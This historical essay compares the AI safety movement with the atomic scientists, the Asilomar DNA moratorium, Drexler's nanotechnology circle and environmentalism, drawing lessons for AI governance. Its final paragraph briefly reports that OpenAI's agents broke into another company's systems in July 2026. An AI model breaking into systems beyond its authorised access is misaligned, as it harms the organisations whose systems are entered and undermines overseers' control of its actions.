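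None of this research can separate the effect of beliefs from the effects of money and access, because the three usually came together. A fellow in a senator's office had a view about AI, a salary paid by a donor, and access to the people who wrote legislation. A better study would take congressional offices that asked for a fellow, and compare the bills and hearings of those that got one with those of similar offices that didn't. It would also need early drafts and staff interviews to establish who proposed each clause and what the office had planned before the fellow came.

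## Comparison with atomic scientists, geneticists and other movements

In 2015 MIRI published two studies of scientists who had tried to prevent a danger from their own field. Katja Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, wrote both, one on Leó Szilárd, the Hungarian physicist who foresaw nuclear weapons, and the other on the 1975 Asilomar conference about genetic engineering. Alexander Berger, who later ran Open Philanthropy, had told her that work on AI safety looked unpromising to him because the danger was unfamiliar, complicated and at least fifteen years away. He also said that few eminent scientists were worried, that most of the remedies would be wasted if the danger never came, and that nobody could learn from repeated attempts. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked whether anyone had succeeded despite similar difficulties.

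Both cases are famous partly because they seemed to turn out well, and Yudkowsky warned in 2006 about the bias this creates. Two other movements help correct for it. The nanotechnologists around Eric Drexler lost nearly all their influence, while environmentalists were so successful that their mistakes affected whole countries.

| Movement | Advocates | What they asked for | Relation to the state | What they won | What they lost |
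|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists | Physicists and chemists, many of whom had built the bomb | International control of atomic energy | Employees and advisers, later suspects | A civilian atomic energy commission; later, a part in arms control treaties | International control, and in some cases their careers |
| Geneticists | Leading molecular biologists | A pause, then safety rules | Dependent on federal grants and wary of legislation | Rules they had written themselves | Seven months of some experiments |
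| Drexler's circle | Engineers and futurists, mostly outside the large laboratories | Research on molecular machines, with voluntary design rules | Hopeful advisers to Congress | A hearing and two official studies | The research money and control of the word "nanotechnology" |
| Environmentalists | Scientists, local campaigners and mass-membership groups | Laws against pollution and, often, an end to nuclear power | Lobbyists, litigants and eventually ministers | Clean air and water laws | Some low-carbon electricity |

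### Szilárd and secrecy

Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before anyone built a bomb. Patents normally make inventions public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, how a patent was supposed to help. Szilárd offered his to the British armed forces on condition that they kept it secret, and by 1936 they had agreed. (AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, names the War Office, but the War Office declined the patent and the Admiralty then took it.) According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's findings, it is unclear whether Szilárd wanted to hide the technology or draw the military's attention to it, and the patent achieved neither.

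Szilárd had more success persuading colleagues not to publish. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he asked physicists in several countries to withhold sensitive results, and many did. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Grace concluded that the paper led several governments to start nuclear programmes. Szilárd's plan was what Yudkowsky later called a unanimous strategy, one that fails if anyone refuses to take part.

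Although Szilárd had pushed for secrecy, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in the summer of 1939 to warn him that a bomb was possible. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but Grace found no sign that it caused the later acceleration of the American programme. She thought Szilárd's secrecy had probably slowed the German programme, though this may have mattered little, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

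MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions. They still reflect well on MIRI, which would have liked an example of one person making a large difference. They describe a man who predicted the technology almost perfectly but had only a modest effect on what happened. Grace's work gives little support to the idea that foresight is the main thing a small group needs.

### The atomic scientists in Washington

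In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd and chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. The Franck Report argued that other countries would have bombs within a few years, however well the United States kept its secrets, so only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. It also argued that attacking Japan without warning would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. The group proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

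In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi, a historian, and Dafoe, of Oxford's Governance of AI programme, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They thanked Carrick Flynn for championing the topic and said that Jason Matheny and Luke Muehlhauser shared their fascination with the period. Several people who built up AI policy work in Washington therefore knew this history well.

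The atomic scientists organised quickly once the bomb was public. Between October and December 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington, where they lobbied, wrote articles and spoke on the radio. Most of the younger ones opposed the army-backed May-Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large role in running domestic atomic energy. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, supported it. The younger scientists won, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

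This was an impressive victory for people with no experience of politics, but the same law imposed severe secrecy on nuclear research, and the civilian commission's main business was making more bombs. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 the scientists gave far more thought to civilian control than to examining the American plans for international control, even though they believed international control mattered more.

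The atomic scientists' ideals were at least as cosmopolitan as those of the AI safety organisations, and some of them wanted a world government. Yet they went straight to politicians, while the Singularity Institute stayed away from them for more than a decade. A belief in serving all humanity evidently does not by itself keep scientists out of politics. The atomic scientists had worked for the state throughout the war, knew officials by name, and had already seen the technology work. None of this was true of Yudkowsky and the Atkinses in 2000.

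### The Baruch Plan

The most detailed proposal for international control came from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority. Oppenheimer led the drafting. The committee assumed that inspectors could not enforce a simple promise not to build bombs. If every country could legally run its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with the product. The committee's March 1946 report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

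The authority would spread its reactors and factories among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the agreement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would start the arms race far ahead. Countries could still run civilian reactors on "denatured" fuel, with an added isotope meant to make it useless for weapons. Other scientists soon pointed out that denaturing was speculative, and it never worked as the committee had hoped.

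President Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He handed mining back to private industry, added swift punishment for violators, and removed the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters. His plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium but let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, complained that this asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to continue.

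The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

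Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even if everyone had handled it better. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb by August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Redrafting the plan could not have solved the inspection problem, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

Secrecy made both forecasting and military planning harder. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Scientists who expected it much sooner could not argue with him properly, because secrecy rules kept each group from knowing what the others knew. The Soviet Union took four years, testing its first bomb in August 1949. Even the American military planned without knowing how many bombs the country had. A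 war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

These findings suggest that better advocacy would not have saved international control, though it might have prevented particular mistakes. The scientists were unprepared for the news of Soviet spying in February 1946 and for Baruch's appointment a month later, and had no effective response to either. George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union, called them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe advise today's experts to spend time learning how politics works, and suggest this may do more good than a little more research. Their own evidence weakens that advice, since Baruch and Acheson understood politics extremely well and failed too.

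### Why "one world" gave way to arms control

In 1946 a group of scientists published a bestselling book called *One World or None*. Within about fifteen years, most scientists who worked on the problem were asking for much less: limits on testing, on particular missiles, and on how many countries had bombs.

Many atomic scientists gave up on Soviet cooperation. By 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted the boldest plan, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. Some suffered at home for their internationalism. In 1948 a congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilárd for publishing an open letter to Stalin. The FBI later collected over 1,500 pages on Einstein. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his career as an adviser.

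The hope for one world had also led to frightening proposals. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, argued in the late 1940s that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war while it alone had the bomb, as part of a plan for lasting peace. Someone who believes that only a single authority can save humanity may accept a great deal of force to create one. In 2002, Bostrom reasoned similarly when he considered pre-emptive action by a powerful state. Yudkowsky also did so, in a sense, when he accepted air strikes on rogue data centres to enforce a moratorium.

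Once both sides were building hydrogen bombs, Russell's threat made no sense. In 1955 he and Einstein issued a manifesto that asked people to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", and two years later 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between the two sides. Participants came as individuals, kept their discussions confidential and reported to officials afterwards. The conferences contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

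The conferences' effect is hard to judge, because governments had their own reasons to want those treaties and the Soviet scientists attended with their government's permission. The dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists since 2023 have the same format and weakness.

Arms control also involved limits that governments could verify and accept. From the 1960s, they could count missile silos by satellite, without an inspector on the ground, which eased the old dilemma about transparency. A country with enough missiles to retaliate after a surprise attack gained little from adding more, so it gave up little by accepting a limit. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, treated the failure of 1946 as a lesson for negotiators preparing for a second round of missile talks.

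AI campaigners have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes it to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing agreements that make doing so easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 and far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed, is an example of this kind of enforcement.

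But partial measures such as arms control left nuclear weapons in place, though they probably made nuclear war less likely. The world's nuclear powers had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and the early treaties limited this growth without reversing it. Zia Mian, who works on nuclear policy at Princeton, sees contradictions in arms control as a way of ending the threat of nuclear war, and points to governments' recent turn away from restraint. Similar partial measures for AI would be less acceptable to anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that a single superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

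### The geneticists' moratorium

The geneticists stopped their own work before anyone had been hurt. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the new molecule into living bacteria next. Robert Pollack, another biologist, objected that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg was annoyed at first, but he dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues.

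The following year, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied, including people who thought the pause unnecessary.

The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, where biologists from many countries drafted safety rules. They sorted experiments into four levels of precaution and listed a further class that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies were not required to follow the guidelines but did so anyway. The NIH relaxed the rules over the years as evidence of safety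 accumulated.

The alarm was wrong as a forecast. Grace found wide agreement that the dangers had been close to non-existent, though scientists still dispute whether Berg and his colleagues should have known this. The useful results were side effects of the rules, which made newcomers to the field learn better habits after they had been handling microbes carelessly. The biologists also gained public trust and avoided a federal law.

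Grace then asked what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose dangerous bacteria escaped about once a month, and better procedures halved the chance. If the bacteria caused only stomach aches, this would halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it would delay that by only about a month. The rules might have worked well against an ordinary disease and hardly at all against the kind of catastrophe that worries MIRI. One of the main precautions was to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was not supposed to survive outside a laboratory, but it turned out to be hardier than its designers thought.

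Asilomar shared with AI safety some of the handicaps on Berger's list. The danger was fairly new and hard to reason about, and mistakes could have been too severe to learn from. But several of the scientists who led the effort later won Nobel Prizes, and they were dealing with experiments their laboratories had already scheduled. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of anything more than five years away. Asilomar therefore offers almost no evidence about whether people can prepare for a danger decades in advance, which was the question that mattered most to MIRI.

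### Who was in the room at Asilomar

Critics objected that the scientists had decided a public question largely by themselves. Historian Sheldon Krimsky pointed out that they considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial and other uses. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion. They also invited few experts in public health or the environment, who might have been less eager for the research to resume.

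Some participants complained about the organisers as well. The committee meant to issue its recommendations without a vote, because it doubted that the meeting would agree. Participants insisted on voting, and nearly all voted in favour. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA, was among the few who voted against. The committee then edited the text again, and some people disliked the new version. Henry Bourne, another critic, said the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to vote as they wished.

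The organisers had answers to some of these criticisms. Journalists made up a large minority of those present, and Berg thought their reports kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal. He and Baltimore also believed the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. A similar process for stem cells later failed because people disagreed about ethics rather than laboratory hazards.

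This defence is reasonable for laboratory precautions, such as which bench and gloves to use. It is weaker on whether to continue the research at all, since everyone who could vote had a career that depended on the answer. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own experiments. The mood changed more because of lawyers than because of conscience. On the last night Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the audience what they might owe if somebody fell ill, and the frightened scientists produced recommendations the next day.

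In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board made up mostly of residents who were not scientists. After several months of study, the board let the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. This is a small example, but it suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they supposed.

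The approach taken at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA outlasted the danger it was meant to address. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* describes a more recent attempt to move past the conference's mindset, which equated safety with keeping organisms inside the laboratory and offers little guidance on crops designed to grow outdoors. For its 2017 meeting on AI, the Future of Life Institute used the same conference centre and also gathered experts to draft principles, but it had no equivalent of the NIH to enforce them.

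### Drexler's circle and the nanotechnology money

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Like the Singularity Institute's founders, they wanted the technology but also feared it. Drexler had warned in his book *Engines of Creation* that machines able to copy themselves could spread uncontrollably and consume the living world.

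After a workshop in 1999, Foresight drafted voluntary guidelines under which designers should never make a replicator that could copy itself in a natural environment, should avoid machines that could evolve, and should build in ways to trace where a device came from. It cited the NIH's DNA rules as a precedent. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought an inspector could check compliance with Foresight's guidelines. But nobody had built a molecular replicator to inspect, and nobody has since.

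Government money changed who spoke for the field. In 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which soon spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Nearly all of it went to chemists and materials scientists working on very small particles, films and tubes. They used Drexler's word, "nanotechnology", for work different from what he had described, and his stories of runaway machines threatened their budgets.

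In April 2003 Peterson testified to a House committee, alongside Ray Kurzweil, about nanotechnology's effects on society. The House bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Foresight's main subject. Before the bill became law in December, its drafters narrowed this to a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practised. An industry association had lobbied against Drexler's ideas. The law still ordered a second study, on responsible development, whose topics included self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence. The law authorised $3.7 billion over four years, and Drexler's programme received essentially none of it.

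The same month, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had helped win support for the federal programme, published a hostile exchange of letters with Drexler. He argued that no mechanical fingers could place atoms one by one, because the fingers would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build complicated molecules. Smalley also accused Drexler of scaring children. In 2006 a National Research Council panel found that it could not reliably predict what Drexler's machines might achieve, and recommended experiments to find out.

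Smalley may well have been right about the chemistry, in which case Drexler's circle lost mainly because its idea did not work. But Congress did not wait for the dispute to be settled. Foresight had no laboratory, no large donor and no allies among the scientists who stood to receive the grants, so those scientists could drop it as soon as it became embarrassing. Drexler later worked on AI at Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

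AI safety could easily have gone the same way when investment in AI surged after 2012. Its organisations avoided this partly because they had wealthy supporters of their own, and partly because some people who shared their concerns were running the laboratories that received the investment. Critics such as Richard Ngo hold this connection to the laboratories against them.

### Environmentalism and nuclear power

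Ngo, who has argued that safety researchers accelerated AI, has also warned that a well-intentioned movement can do enormous damage once it is powerful. In a 2024 talk to effective altruists in Boston, he used environmentalism as his example. He claimed that environmentalists caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He also blamed environmental law for delaying clean energy, the campaign against overpopulation for terrible harm in poor countries, and opponents of genetically modified crops for keeping vitamin-enriched rice from children who needed it. He told the audience to discount his claims by about a fifth, and credited environmentalists with helping to fund solar power.

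There is more reason to doubt the claim about nuclear power. In the United States, utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, then ordered no more for decades. Orders had mostly collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as electricity demand was growing more slowly and high interest rates made large plants expensive. Lawsuits and new safety rules added delays and costs, so campaigners share some of the responsibility. France also had large protests, but its government built more than 50 reactors, which still produce about two thirds of the country's electricity.

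The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power avoided about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009. By a rough calculation, three times as much nuclear power would have avoided another 128 billion tonnes, about a seventh of the nearly 900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide the world emitted from fossil fuels in the same period. That would have been a large reduction, but most of the warming would still have happened, because much of it comes from cars, factories, heating and farms.

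A more modest version of Ngo's claim is defensible. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany, where the Greens had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, shut eight reactors almost immediately and closed the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and other fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Climate change was well known by 2011, so closing the reactors was a worse mistake than opposing nuclear power in the early 1970s, when campaigners were thinking about accidents, waste and weapons.

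The German case is therefore most useful as a warning about movements that keep their demands after the facts have changed. Ngo listed ways AI safety might do similar harm, such as concentrating power over AI, creating so much paperwork that companies cannot use safety techniques, or worsening relations with China. A ban could also outlast the reasons for it. MIRI wants the ban in its draft agreement to end one day, but officials who had spent twenty years enforcing it might be slow to lift it.

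Ngo told the audience that large-scale politics requires good character and adaptability more than bold bets. He argued that a company that fails just goes bust, whereas an attempt to shape AI regulation can do massive harm. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the environmentalists he criticised also removed lead from petrol and cut the smoke that had killed thousands in cities, with the same confidence and methods.

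### Where the comparisons fail

Toby Ord (2022), who also studied the Manhattan Project for lessons about AI, advised readers to treat its history as another traveller's account of a nearby land rather than as a map. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one different decision might have changed its outcome. Some differences between these cases and AI are large enough to reverse the lessons.

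The atomic scientists and geneticists had developed the technologies they warned about. Berg could stop the experiment that caused the most concern by cancelling his own plans, and the physicists could explain to senators what an atomic bomb did because they had built one. The founders of the AI safety organisations were mostly outsiders to AI research. When Yudkowsky called for caution in the early 2000s, he ran no laboratory and few people in the field had heard of him. Eminent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the calls for caution much later, when the research no longer depended on any one of them.

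The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including those of Szilárd and Asilomar. Scientists and firms were more likely to restrain themselves when the risk was obvious, the field was small, eminent scientists and gatekeepers such as journals supported restraint, and the government seemed ready to intervene if they did nothing. In 2026, AI met some of these conditions, including support from eminent scientists. But the field had become huge, its leading companies could release products without a journal's permission, and the American president had promised never to hold AI back.

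Ownership may be the most important difference. The American government owned the bomb, and the NIH could cut off a biologist's grant. Private companies develop the leading AI systems with their own and their investors' money, so no single funder can impose a rule. Berg told Grace that Congress lost interest in restricting genetic engineering once people saw it could make money, and he advised scientists with concerns to ally with the public before commercial interests arrive. The Future of Life Institute began its public campaigns on superintelligence several years after those interests had arrived in AI. Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, also doubted that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be possible now, because competition is fiercer and commercial pressure greater.

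The features that made arms control work may also be missing. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, whereas extra warheads stopped being useful once a country could retaliate. They also expect verifying what rivals are doing with AI to be harder than detecting a nuclear test. And AI is already part of the economy, while nuclear power was only a hope in 1946. They are a little too pessimistic about verification, at least for the biggest projects, because chips are concentrated in large data centres, but this doesn't help with the other two problems.

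Finally, no catastrophe had shown what advanced AI could do. Asilomar proves that scientists can act without one, but the biologists gave up only a few kinds of experiment for seven months. Governments considered handing the atomic bomb to an international body only after it had destroyed two cities at the end of a world war, and even then they refused. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which alarmed many people in the field but killed nobody. Two months later Trump could still call the danger from AI a hoax, whereas nobody could have said that about the atomic bomb in 1946.
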